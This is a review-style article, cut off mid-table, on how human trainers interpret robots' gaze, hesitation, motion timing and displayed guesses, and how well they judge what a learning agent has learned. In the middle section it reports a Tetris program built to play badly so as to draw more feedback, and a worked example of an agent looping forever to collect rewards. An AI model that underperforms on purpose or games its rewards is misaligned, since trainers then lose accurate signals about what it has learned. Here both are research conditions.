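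All seven noticed the gaze, but none could say exactly what caused it. They thought Junior was confused or could not see the object, which was close enough to get them to move the object as Junior needed. In the group without the gaze, people hesitated because they expected the robot to start at any moment, and two of them had to ask the experimenter for help.

It is less clear whether the gaze made people respond faster. The average delay was 11.7 seconds with the gaze and 13.6 without it, a difference that was not significant. After Thomaz and Cakmak removed one outlying participant from the gaze group, its average fell to 5.9 seconds and the difference became significant. The degrees of freedom show that the tests counted each error separately and that this participant accounted for 23 of about 97 errors. Errors by the same person are not independent, so even the significant result is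 weaker than it looks.

With Junior, a vague understanding was enough because there was an obvious thing to do. A learner that needs a particular example has to communicate more. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz studied such a learner, a humanoid robot called Simon that learned to recognise pairs of paper shapes, such as a small circle above a large one (a "snowman"). Simon kept a list of all the rules that fitted the examples so far and looked for a new example on which those rules disagreed most.

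In a simpler version with single shapes, suppose the rule is "red" and the teacher starts with a small red circle. Seven rules fit: red, small, circle, and the four combinations of these. Showing the same circle again would leave all seven. Showing a small green circle and saying it does not belong rules out three. Showing a large red circle and a small red square, and saying both belong, then leaves only "red".

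To request an example, Simon pointed at the piece to replace, looked at the group of shapes that contained the new piece, and lit its ears in the new piece's colour. For example, pointing at the bottom piece and looking at the small circles, with its ears lit red, meant "Can we put the small red circle here?" When a teacher tested it on an example, Simon could also shrug to show it was unsure of its answer. The teachers knew that the robot might try to communicate, but not how.

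Chao and colleagues ran a pilot study with nine people, seven of whom saw these gestures. Five of the seven did not understand the requests. Some thought that Simon was pointing at a relevant shape, or that red ears meant it was angry. They did understand the shrug and responded by giving more examples, but often ones that Simon could already classify. About 30% of their examples ruled out nothing, compared with 16% for the two people who saw no gestures.

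| Teachers | Number | Average accuracy of what Simon learned | Average teaching time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the requests | 2 | 94% | 20 |
| Saw the requests but misread them | 5 | 71% | 32 |
| Saw no requests or shrugs | 2 | 80% | 25 |

The 80% comes from a table in the paper, but the text gives 71% for this group too. None of the differences is statistically reliable with so few people. The two who understood Simon may also have been better teachers to begin with, because the researchers could not assign people to understand it.

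Still, the pilot shows how a signal can do harm even when people understand its general meaning. A teacher who learns that the robot is unsure, but not what it is unsure about, may keep giving lessons that add nothing new. Chao and colleagues suspect that the gestures also discouraged people from working through the shapes systematically, as the two teachers who saw no gestures did. They postponed the full experiment until Simon could speak or pick up the pieces itself.

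The two people who understood the requests both wanted more say in the teaching, and one described an urge to "disobey". The people whose robot made no requests wished it could ask questions or tell them what it didn't understand.

### What else a pause can mean

Most robots have no expressive face or coloured ears, but people can see how fast any robot moves. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, researchers varied the timing of a robot arm's movement, but not its path, as it carried a cup from a table to a handover point. They first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words. Many answers concerned confidence or competence, but the words people used included "careful" and "deliberate" as well as "hesitant" and "indecisive". The difference matters for teaching, because a trainer might leave a careful robot alone but help a hesitant one.

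Another 40 people rated the arm on five scales after watching it move fast or slowly, with or without a pause. The pause made the arm seem less confident, but also less competent, less natural and more negative in disposition. Moving slowly also made it seem less confident, although the effect was smaller, and made the cup look heavier. A trainer who sees a slow arm could therefore conclude that the robot is unsure or that its load is heavy.

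Changes of speed were even harder to interpret. In another experiment with 40 people, more changes generally made the robot seem less confident. But when the arm started fast and then slowed down, people rated it as more confident than when its speed changed in other ways. Many commented that it was slowing down for a smooth handover.

*Expressive Robot Motion Timing* also includes a mathematical model of how people might infer confidence. It assumes that observers expect a robot to gather information as it moves, and to gather more of it if it starts out unsure. The robot's certainty is its precision, τ, which is one divided by the variance of its belief. Its final precision is

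τ_final = τ_start + Σ Δ*t* × τ_obs / (1 + *r*|*v*|)

where Δ*t* is the time spent on each part of the path, *v* is the speed there, τ_obs is the precision the robot gains per unit of time when standing still, and *r* sets how much worse its observations become as it speeds up. The observer expects the robot to choose a timing that keeps both the total duration and the final uncertainty low. A robot that already knows what it needs has no reason to stop, so a pause is evidence that it started with a low τ.

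The term for speed is needed because the movements with and without a pause took the same total time, so duration alone could not explain why the pause mattered. With the best-fitting value, *r* = 100, one second of standing still provides about as much information as 51 seconds of moving at half a radian per second.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the average confidence ratings, while the same fitting procedure reached only 0.3 on random data. But there were only eight timings to fit, and the best *r* was the largest value the researchers tried, so a larger one might have fitted better. They modelled perceived weight separately, and neither model covers how someone decides whether a slow arm is unsure or carrying something heavy.

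People can judge how confident a robot is when its timing is closely tied to its confidence. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, built a robot arm that picked up puzzle pieces according to spoken instructions. In one version, the less sure the arm was of the instruction, the more slowly it moved and the longer it waited above the piece, up to three seconds. It waited 0.6 seconds at a confidence of 0.8 and 2.4 seconds at 0.2. In the other version, it moved at a constant speed and always waited 1.5 seconds. Both versions changed course if the speaker corrected them.

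Eleven people watched videos of the robot with and without variation in its speed and waiting time, and rated its confidence after each piece. Their ratings correlated with its internal confidence at 0.73 with the variation and 0.40 without it. The lower correlation is still well above zero, perhaps because a robot that starts towards the wrong piece and turns back looks unsure at any speed.

Two features of the study limit how far this result generalises. The researchers told the observers to rate confidence, so nobody had to work out for themselves that the waiting meant doubt. The robot's confidence about where to put a piece was also designed to depend on time, staying at its maximum for four seconds after the last action and then falling. Observers who gave lower ratings when an exchange took longer would have matched part of the robot's internal measure without reading its movement.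 Hough and Schlangen draw only tentative conclusions about people who interact with a robot directly.

More recent work tries to distinguish between kinds of doubt. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* describes a robot arm's movement by how far it commits to its goal and how much it looks around. An arm that approaches while scanning the scene is meant to look curious, one that goes back and forth looks hesitant, and one that retreats while scanning looks afraid. For every movement tested, observers chose the intended description more often than any other, and more often than chance. The distinction could matter to a trainer, because a curious robot may be about to find the answer itself, while a hesitant one may need help. The study did not test whether trainers would treat the two differently.

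In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) collected hesitant movements from 14 dancers, 11 of whom guided a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks. The dancers produced slight, significant and extreme hesitancy on request. The dataset could help designers produce graded signals, but the researchers did not test whether observers can tell the three levels apart. They also note that a pause may look like caution in one setting and a malfunction in another.

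### How people read confidence in other people

Trainers probably read a robot's behaviour using habits they learned from watching people. *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions* (Patel, Fleming and Kilner, 2012) tested how well those habits work. Participants saw two images in quick succession and decided which one contained a patch with higher contrast than the rest. They answered by moving a marble into one of two holes, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Participants moved faster when they were more confident.

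Thirteen of them then watched 390 clips of two other people's hands doing the task and guessed how confident those people had been. Every clip started 0.3 seconds before the hand moved, so observers could not use the time taken to decide. Their guesses still correlated with the other person's actual confidence, and 12 of the 13 relied significantly on the duration of the movement. They also generally gave higher ratings to correct choices, though the people in the clips were much better at telling their own right answers from wrong ones.

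People's movements show doubt even when they aren't trying to communicate it. According to *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, people typically start to move before they have finished deciding, and some of their remaining indecision shows in the movement. A robot that finishes its computation before it moves won't show doubt this way unless its designers make it do so. It may also slow down because of a weak motor, for example, and someone used to watching people could mistake this for doubt.

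Observers also differ in what counts as slow. Of the 13 people in the study by Patel and colleagues, 11 judged the hands relative to their own speed. Those who moved more slowly than the people in the clips tended to rate them as more confident than themselves, and those who moved faster tended to rate them as less confident. Two trainers could therefore read the same robot differently, though this may apply less to robots than to people. In *Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution*, which included patients with movement disorders, the link between how people move and how they read movement was specific to human actions.

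People's beliefs about a machine also affect how confident it looks to them. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had 113 people watch a supposed person and a supposed robot choose which of two images contained a faint pattern. Faster answers looked more confident in both cases, and speed mattered somewhat more for the robot. The two behaved identically, but observers rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 on average and the person's at 46. The gap narrowed as they watched.

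In another of their experiments, 57 people first saw one algorithm answer correctly 79% of the time and another 54%. Both algorithms then answered correctly about 65% of the time, but people still saw more confidence in the one that had done better before. A trainer whose robot starts well might likewise overlook signs of doubt later, when the task becomes harder.

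## How well can people judge what an agent has learned by watching it?

To choose the next lesson, a trainer needs to know what the agent has learned, and often has only its behaviour to go on. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied what people infer when they watch an agent learn but cannot teach it. It is easier to tell what these observers understand than what a trainer does in a live lesson, where the trainer's expectations shape the feedback and the feedback changes the agent's behaviour. On average, observers noticed which of two robots was progressing faster at each stage, but some thought a robot was not learning when it was.

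### Two robots and 34 observers

The researchers began by interviewing nine people, five of whom had some experience of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The participants watched videos of a virtual character learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and said aloud what they thought was going on in its "brain". The researchers isolated 264 statements, of which 127 fell into four themes: the character's goals (23), its knowledge (36), how it made decisions (50) and how it learned (18). People sometimes credited the character with goals it didn't have, such as reaching the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards did not include safety.

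The larger study took place online with 34 people, the same ones who suggested how to help a cleaning robot and a robot with a medicine box. The two robots learned in different ways:

| | Cleaning robot | Medicine robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Clean two patches of dirt and reach the exit without breaking vases | Push a box across a table to a target |
| Learning method | Q-learning, with a table of values for each action in each situation | Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, which estimates values for continuous movements |
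| Training | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 steps |
| Researchers saved a copy every | 500 attempts | 1,000 steps |
| Length of video | 94 seconds | 192 seconds |

Hilpert and colleagues cut each video into an early, a middle and a late clip. After every clip, participants rated from 0 to 100% how far the robot had learned its task, then answered an open question on each of the four themes. The researchers broke the 816 answers (34 × 6 × 4) down into 1,105 statements. Early on, people often said the robot lacked knowledge or was exploring its surroundings, but such comments had almost disappeared by the last clips. Although everyone had read an introduction to reinforcement learning, only eight statements explained the robot's learning in those terms.

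The questions may have encouraged people to describe the robots as if they were human. Someone asked what a robot knows, or how it makes decisions, will probably describe it as knowing things and making decisions. One researcher categorised most of the statements, and the study does not report how often a second person would have categorised them the same way.

The average progress ratings rose from stage to stage for both robots. Observers thought the cleaning robot was learning faster early in training and the medicine robot was learning faster later. The robots' rewards followed the same pattern.

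A steady rise is weak evidence that people can read a robot's progress. Participants knew that the robot was learning, so if they watched the clips in order, they could have expected each one to show improvement. The change in which robot seemed faster is more convincing, because participants could not have guessed it from the order of the clips. Still, the comparison covers only the shape of the average curves. Total reward is not a percentage, so it cannot show whether a rating of 60% was too high or too low, and individual errors may have cancelled out in the averages. Huang and colleagues avoided the mismatch of scales in their sorting task by measuring mental model discrepancy, which puts the rating and the agent's performance on the same scale.

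### When learning does not show

In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) re-examined the 816 answers and 204 teaching suggestions from the same people for misunderstandings and found three kinds. Some observers mistook exploration for aimlessness and concluded that the robot was "not learning here at all". Others accepted that it was learning but mistook slow progress for a fault. One thought its knowledge "vanishes" when it made another error, and another attributed its success to "an accidental movement". A third group thought the robot had its priorities wrong, for example by avoiding furniture so strictly that it got stuck. The paper describes these misunderstandings as frequent but does not report how many people held each one.

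An example shows how learning can remain invisible. Suppose a cleaning robot has to choose between going left to a patch of dirt, worth 0.5 points, and going right to the exit, worth 1 point. Either choice ends the attempt. The robot estimates what each direction is worth, and after each attempt it moves the estimate for the direction it took a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It already values left correctly at 0.5, but it has never gone right, so its estimate for right starts at zero. It normally takes the direction with the higher estimate, but on 10% of attempts it chooses at random, so it goes right 5% of the time.

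| Times the robot has gone right | Estimated value of right | Estimated value of left | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | left |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | left |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.50 | left |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.50 | left |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 | right |

The robot takes 140 attempts on average to go right seven times. Throughout those attempts, an observer sees it go left 95% of the time and apparently fail to build on its occasional successes. Then it suddenly starts going right 95% of the time. An observer could correctly call the early right turns random but would be mistaken to conclude that the robot learned nothing from them.

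Progress ratings can match the reward curve even when the explanations behind them are wrong. The robot earns more and looks more competent after the switch, so someone who rates it by how competent it looks will follow the curve closely, even if they think it learned nothing for 140 attempts and then got lucky. The rating and the reward both depend on what the robot does, and neither reflects the estimate that was rising all along. Hilpert and colleagues used cumulative reward as their measure of actual progress, so the agreement shows that people could see performance improve, but not that they could detect learning before performance improved.

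The delay grows when a reward lies several steps away. The first time a robot reaches the exit, only its estimate for the last step changes. Each time it repeats the route, the change reaches one step further back. On a ten-step route, the robot would have to succeed ten times before its estimate for the first step rose above zero.

The videos made learning even harder to see. They showed attempts by saved copies of the robots, with up to 500 training attempts between one copy of the cleaning robot and the next. A saved copy does not learn as it moves, so observers who saw no learning during a single attempt were right. Observers could also think a robot had lost knowledge when the next error came from a different copy, after hundreds of training attempts that the videos did not show.

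### A signal for hidden learning

*Grounding Insight* proposes a signal that would tell trainers when a robot has just learned something. It uses the prediction error, the difference between what the robot expected from an action and what it now has reason to expect:

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*Q*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) − *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *Q* is the robot's estimate of an action's value in a given situation, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The signal, which the paper calls Insight, averages the size of the last *N* errors:

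Insightₜ = (1/*N*) Σ |δₜ₋ᵢ|, for *i* = 1 to *N*

The absolute value gives equal weight to outcomes that are better or worse than expected by the same amount, since the robot learns from both. The average keeps the signal visible for several steps.

In the example, the robot's first right turn produces an error of 1. With *N* = 5, Insight rises to 0.2 for five attempts and then returns to zero. A trainer who saw this would know that the robot had learned something from the apparent accident. But the seventh right turn, which changes the robot's behaviour, raises Insight to only 0.11, because the error shrinks each time. Insight peaks at about 0.44 shortly after the switch, when the robot goes right on every attempt and five errors fall within the same window. A high Insight value therefore need not come before a change in behaviour.

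Hilpert and colleagues tested Insight only in simulation, not on trainers. They recreated the cleaning task with five series of 300 attempts each. The largest peaks in Insight came in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot began to collect rewards more often. On later runs along a settled route, the peak moved back from the exit towards the start as the robot revised its estimates for earlier steps. Insight then faded gradually, so it revealed learning that continued after the robot's behaviour had stopped changing. They left it to future experiments to test whether trainers would understand the signal or teach better with it.

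Trainers could easily misread the Insight signal. Low Insight can mean that the robot has mastered the task or that it is stuck. According to the paper, trainers should be able to tell which by checking whether the behaviour is what they want. High Insight does not always mean useful learning. If a square gave a reward of 0 or 1 at random, the robot's estimate would settle near 0.5, but each visit would still produce an error of about 0.5. In the simulation, breaking a vase produced by far the highest average signal. The robot soon avoided the vases, so it had few chances to correct its estimates there. A trainer who took high Insight as a sign of understanding might think the robot learned most when it broke vases.

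### What trainers assume about how a robot learns

People who think that a robot isn't learning may try to fix the wrong thing. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert and colleagues quote a participant who said the robot "needs to be programmed to learn from its mistakes", although it was already learning from them. Others wanted to add sensors, or to tell the robot where the dirt and vases were. This last suggestion assumes that the robot can combine facts with what it has learned from experience, but its table stores only the values of actions and has no place for a map. What the participants wanted to teach also depended on whether they compared the robot with its own earlier performance or with the requirements of the task, so the same clumsy push could count as progress or as failure.

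A trainer may also misjudge when a robot learns. Dallas and colleagues argue that teachers expect a learner to adapt during a lesson, as a person would, and notice learning only when its behaviour changes. But many robots update only at the end of an attempt or after the whole session, so a trainer who expects a response to each correction sees none. None of the 20 studies in their review had a robot that relied purely on continuous updating. In one, the robot changed position between demonstrations but learned only after the last one. People who taught it cared more about giving varied demonstrations than people whose robot stayed still. The movement gave them a reason to vary their teaching, but it did not show that the robot had learned anything.

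Rewards cause a different misunderstanding when a trainer gives them to tell the agent that an action was correct, but the agent tries to collect as many as possible. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people's feedback suits a learner that treats rewards as messages or one that tries to maximise them. Suppose a dog is two steps from the door of a house. It gets a treat worth 1 for each step towards the door and nothing for stepping back, and a treat's value is multiplied by 0.9 for each step the dog has to wait for it. Going straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while walking forwards and backwards forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + ... = 5.3. A dog that wants as many treats as possible will therefore never enter the house, although one that uses the treats to work out what its owner means will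 go inside.

In the first experiment, 39 people rated single steps by 24 virtual dogs in a garden with nine squares, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also said which sequences of rewards and punishments they thought a dog would like. Judged by those answers, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that would make it worthwhile for a dog to go round in circles. Even a loop that crossed the forbidden flowerbeds earned an average of +1.20, where the highest rating on the scale counted as +1.

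Participants differed in what they rewarded. Ho and colleagues identified one group of 15 who rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, and another of 16 who rewarded the dog for being on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. An agent that took every reward as approval of its direction would misinterpret the second group's feedback.

In this experiment each dog took only one step, so participants never saw one exploit their rewards. But in later experiments people trained agents over many steps, including agents that did try to maximise reward, and Ho and colleagues found the same strong tendency to use rewards as messages. This suggests it may be easier to change how the agent interprets feedback than how people give it. The virtual dog in Peng and colleagues' experiment already treats a reward as evidence about the task its trainer has in mind, so rewarding every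 good step cannot lead it to exploit the rewards.

### Does a learner's performance change the feedback it receives?

Trainers' beliefs do not always affect their teaching. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had students give positive or negative feedback to a program playing Tetris. The program learned to predict the feedback for each possible placement of a falling piece and chose the placement with the highest prediction. Of the 57 students in the analysis, 27 knew they were teaching the program, and the other 30 thought they were criticising a recording.

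The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback, and their programs learned to play about equally well. Knox and colleagues calculated that the data were more than four times as likely if the students' role made no difference as if it did. But the instructions may have hidden a difference. They told students to press a key if the program made a good or bad move, which left students who didn't think they were teaching little room to respond less often. For the next experiment, the researchers asked students to respond only when they felt it was necessary.

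That experiment tested whether a program could get more feedback by playing badly when its trainer's attention seemed to drift. One version always made the move it rated best. Another made worse moves when the trainer responded less often. A third also made bad moves, but based on the pattern of feedback from someone else's session, not its own trainer's. Peng and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog lacked this kind of control.

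Across all 79 students, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly, and the programs that made deliberate mistakes learned to play worse. Knox and colleagues then looked only at students who had trained their programs successfully, since a deliberate mistake stands out only if the program otherwise plays well. Among these, the program that reacted to its trainer received more feedback than the one that always played its best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The paper's conclusion that deliberate mistakes increase feedback is tentative because it rests on groups of 10 and 16 people, selected by how well their programs learned. The extra feedback also did not improve learning.

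A robot's overall record seems to matter more. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm to a different place whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake. For half of them, the robot was heading for success on 48 of its 64 attempts, and for the other half on only 16. Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the good robot too much and the poor robot too little, but found the opposite:

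| | Good robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures, calculated from the rates above | about 1% | about 26% |

They suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue is also possible, because the poor robot needed three times as many corrections, but people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the reverse of what fatigue would produce.

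The last row matters for a robot that treats silence as approval. When a supervisor lets the poorly performing robot carry on, the robot is wrong about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1% for that robot and 7.1% for the good one, and warn designers against relying on silence when a robot performs well. Their figures do not fit the other rates in the paper. Averaging each person's rate instead of pooling everyone's attempts would change the calculated values, but not enough to explain the difference.

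The researchers also varied how clearly the arm's path revealed its destination. "Legible" movements exaggerated the direction of the target, "predictable" ones took an efficient route, and "illegible" ones first headed somewhere else. The type of movement had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary. One reason may be that people waited until late in the movement, when the destination was probably obvious whatever path the arm had taken. With legible and predictable movements, the arm had covered about 85% of its path before people corrected the good robot and about 95% before they corrected the poor one. The study could also have missed a modest effect, because it had only ten people for each combination of competence and movement.

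Participants thought the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a robot's record, not how their corrections would affect its learning.

### Do people misjudge human learners too?

Teachers also misjudge what other people will learn. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) told 20 people how a machine worked. It had five blocks, A to E, and switched on whenever both B and E were on top of it. Each teacher chose examples to show ten learners who knew nothing about the machine. On average, the teachers gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7. But when asked which of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would switch the machine on, only half of the 200 learners got at least 30 right.

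Aboody and colleagues tested the teachers' examples on a program that started with a list of possible rules and eliminated those that did not fit. When the list held only the 30 simplest rules, such as "B and E" or "B or E", the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers were enough to identify the right one. With 120 rules, including "B, and either E or C", the examples from only five teachers were enough. Human learners considered even more possibilities. Forty-five of them gave explanations of entirely the wrong kind, for instance that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the letters had to spell a word. The teachers chose useful examples but did not anticipate how many other ideas a beginner might have.

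Another 200 learners saw the same examples after learning how two similar machines worked. Of these, 75% explained the rule correctly, compared with 52% of the earlier learners, and only seven gave the wrong kind of explanation. The examples worked better once the learners' ideas were closer to what the teachers had assumed.

These teachers never saw their learners, so the study shows that people can misjudge a learner's starting point but doesn't test whether they misread its behaviour. Contact with learners does not always prevent misjudgement. Aboody and colleagues cite a study by Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) in which college students tutored schoolchildren for up to two hours. The tutors could ask questions throughout but still tended to overestimate what the children knew at the end.

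*Does the public know what researchers know?* (2023) reports that adults, by contrast, tend to underestimate young children's abilities, and that they judge visible ones, such as the words a child says, more accurately than hidden ones, such as memory span. The observers who thought a robot was learning nothing made a similar mistake, because they could not see its estimates rising.

People also use rewards and punishments to communicate with each other. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* (2021) that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates what was wrong. This habit causes more trouble with machines because an agent that only adds up rewards cannot work out what such a punishment means, whereas a human learner usually can.

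Human teachers also consider what a learner believes, at least to some extent. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025), people designed necklaces to teach recurring patterns of beads. A model based on reasoning about the learner's beliefs predicted their choices better than one based only on a preference for simple necklaces, although people's examples were still simpler than the first model predicted.

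Teachers can also misjudge why a learner succeeds. In the six experiments of *Causal illusions in the classroom* (2020), people who saw many students do well wrongly concluded that an ineffective teaching method had worked. A trainer whose robot improves through its own practice could likewise credit their feedback.

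## Does it help to see what the agent expects the trainer to do next?

An agent that learns from demonstrations gives its trainer little behaviour to interpret, because the trainer does all the acting. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a learner that shows what it expects the trainer to do next. In their sorting task, the trainer picks up an object, the learner indicates which bin it expects, and the trainer then puts the object in the correct bin. Trainers see these guesses as they teach, so they don't have to stop the lesson to test the learner. Sophie's gaze, by contrast, showed which actions the agent itself was considering.

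The guesses helped people teach a learner that had started with a wrong assumption, but not a learner that could not represent the rule. Showing how confident the learner was in its guess made no significant difference to how people taught or how well the learner did.

### How the learner makes its guess

The learner's belief *b* gives a probability to each possible sorting rule. A rule θ is a set of weights for features such as the distance between an object and a bin, or whether their shapes match. Because trainers make mistakes, each rule makes the correct bin likely but not certain. To predict where the trainer will put an object *s*, the learner averages over the rules:

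*P*(*a* | *s*) = Σ *b*(θ) *P*(*a* | *s*, θ)

Here *a* stands for a bin. The learner indicates the most probable bin, *â*, and moves faster the more probable that bin is:

*v* = *v*_max × *P*(*â* | *s*)

In the experiments, the objects lay in two rings around three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Suppose a learner already knows the inner-ring rule and considers three possible rules for the outer ring: nearest bin, same shape or same colour. Under each rule, the prescribed bin has a probability of 0.9 and the other two bins have 0.05 each. The learner starts out wrongly confident in "nearest bin", giving it a probability of 0.9 and the other two rules 0.05 each.

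The trainer picks up a square from the outer ring. Bin 1 is the nearest, bin 2 matches its shape and bin 3 matches its colour. The learner gives bin 1 a probability of 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.815, and each of the others about 0.09, so it moves towards bin 1 at 82% of its top speed. The trainer knows that the square belongs in bin 2, and can see from this one guess that the learner is wrong about the outer ring.

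The next table shows what the learner would do with another outer-ring object after different demonstrations, if the three rules again pointed to three different bins.

| Demonstrations so far | Belief in nearest, shape, colour | Guess | Share of top speed | Probability of the correct bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | nearest bin | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| One inner-ring object | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | nearest bin | 0.82 | 0.09 |
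| One outer-ring object | 0.49, 0.49, 0.03 | tie between nearest and same shape | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Two outer-ring objects | 0.05, 0.94, 0.00 | same shape | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The inner ring is like the virtual dog's corridor. All three rules agree on inner-ring objects, so demonstrations with them teach the learner nothing, and its guesses about them are fast and correct from the start. A trainer who shows only these objects will never see a wrong guess and may conclude that the learner has learned everything.

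The example also shows why confidence might be worth displaying. The learner's guess changes only when a different bin becomes the most probable. If its belief in "nearest bin" fell from 0.90 to 0.60, it would still guess the same bin but move noticeably more slowly.

### How an ideal teacher would use the guess

To work out how much the guesses could help, Huang and colleagues modelled an ideal teacher. This teacher knows the task and knows how the learner updates its belief after a demonstration. It does not know what the learner believed at the start or which features it can represent, so it keeps a list of possible learners and gives each one a probability. When the real learner makes a guess, the teacher updates the list by Bayes' rule:

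*P*(learner | guess, speed) ∝ *P*(learner) × *P*(guess | learner) × *P*(speed | learner)

The likelihood of the guess is the probability that this possible learner would give to the bin. The likelihood of the speed comes from a normal curve centred on the speed this learner would move at, with a standard deviation of 5% of the top speed. After the demonstration, the teacher works out how each learner on the list would have changed its belief.

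Suppose an open-minded learner gives each rule a probability of one third, while a biased learner favours the nearest bin. The teacher initially thinks the learner is ten times more likely to be open-minded than biased. An open-minded learner would guess bin 1 with probability 0.33, and a biased one with probability 0.815. Seeing that guess alone therefore raises the teacher's probability that the learner is biased from 9% to 20%.

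The teacher learns far more from the speed. An open-minded learner would move at 33% of its top speed, not 82%, a gap of almost ten standard deviations, so an ideal teacher would be practically certain that the learner is biased. A person is unlikely to read speed anywhere near this precisely, so a human trainer can probably learn less from a display of confidence than the model implies.

The teacher then chooses the object *s* and bin *a* that it expects to improve the learner most:

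(*s**, *a**) = argmax E[*g*(*b*_next)]

Here *b*_next is the learner's belief after the demonstration, and *g* is the learner's performance, measured as the average probability it gives to the correct bin. The teacher averages over the learners on its list because it does not know which one it is teaching. In the example, the teacher would choose an outer-ring object, which raises the probability the biased learner gives to the correct bin from 0.09 to 0.46.

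Without the guess, the teacher would probably choose the same object but misjudge the result. It would expect an open-minded learner to give the correct bin a probability of 0.82 after the demonstration. The biased learner would give it only 0.46, so the teacher might stop or move on too soon.

Huang and colleagues also modelled a simpler teacher, which keeps a single running estimate of the learner's belief instead of a list of possible learners. The teacher revises this estimate only when the learner's guess, or the speed of that guess, contradicts it. If the teacher also treated expected guesses as new evidence, it would gradually make even a perfect estimate worse.

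### What the simulations found

The simulated task had three bins and 50 objects, each described by three features. Huang and colleagues compared both kinds of teacher with one that chose objects at random, and tested three ways in which a learner could differ from what its teacher assumed:

- **Wrong starting belief:** the learner strongly favoured a randomly chosen rule.
- **Missing feature:** the learner ignored one of the three features.
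- **Separate rule for each bin:** the learner considered only the features of the object, so it could not represent a match between an object and a bin.

Seeing the guesses improved teaching only for the learner with the wrong starting belief. The other two could not learn the task, whatever examples the teacher chose. The guesses still helped teachers judge how much these two learners knew, which they overestimated when they couldn't see the guesses. The teacher that kept a list of possible learners soon used the guesses to estimate the learner's performance almost perfectly.

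That teacher had an easy problem because it had only a few possible learners to consider. In the missing-feature case, its list held four, one with every feature and three that each lacked a different one. In the case of separate rules for each bin, there were only two possibilities. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the true learner is on the list may be a strong assumption. A person who has never considered that a robot might be unable to compare shapes could see many wrong guesses before suspecting it.

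People also choose examples less well than an ideal teacher would. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz found that people who taught a robot without instructions fell short of the best strategy in several ways, but could teach much faster when they followed it. The simulations therefore show how guesses could help a teacher who draws the right conclusions from them.

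### How to measure what the trainer gets wrong

For the experiments with people, Huang and colleagues calculated the mental model discrepancy separately for the inner-ring and outer-ring rules:

discrepancy = (rating − 1)/6 − *g*

The rating is how strongly the trainer agrees, from 1 to 7, that the learner has correctly learned the rule, and *g* is the learner's performance on the objects the rule covers. A positive result again means the trainer overestimated the learner.

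They took the idea from *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), which followed up the pilot study with Simon, the robot with coloured ears. Simon could now ask for examples aloud. In the study, 24 people taught it four concepts and estimated what percentage of future examples it would identify correctly. When Simon asked no questions, people overestimated its accuracy on average, and only six of the 24 taught it the exact concept. When it asked questions, they underestimated its accuracy and kept teaching after it had finished learning. Overestimating a learner can therefore leave it with only part of the concept, while underestimating it mostly wastes the trainer's time.

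Replacing the percentage with a rating makes the result harder to interpret. A learner that chooses among three bins at random has a performance of 0.33. A trainer who correctly and strongly denies that it has learned the rule gives a rating of 1 and gets a discrepancy of −0.33, while a less certain trainer who gives a rating of 3 gets a discrepancy of zero. The measure is therefore more useful for detecting large overestimates than for identifying the best-informed trainer.

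### How people taught the virtual learner

The 87 people in the online study, recruited through Mechanical Turk, practised on a different task and passed a quiz on the sorting rules. Huang and colleagues then asked them to teach the rules with as few examples as possible. Each person taught the same type of learner twice, first without guesses and then with them. In the second round, a virtual character moved towards the bin it expected and announced its guess. Once the object was in the correct bin, the character acknowledged whether it had been wrong.

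The learner considered 1,024 possible sets of weights. An open-minded learner gave them all the same probability, a biased one strongly favoured the nearest bin for every object, and a third type had no shape feature, so it could not represent the outer-ring rule. The guesses affected the three types differently:

| Type of learner | Trainer's estimate at the end | Teaching | Learner's final performance |
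|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | more accurate for both rules | no increase reported | no significant difference |
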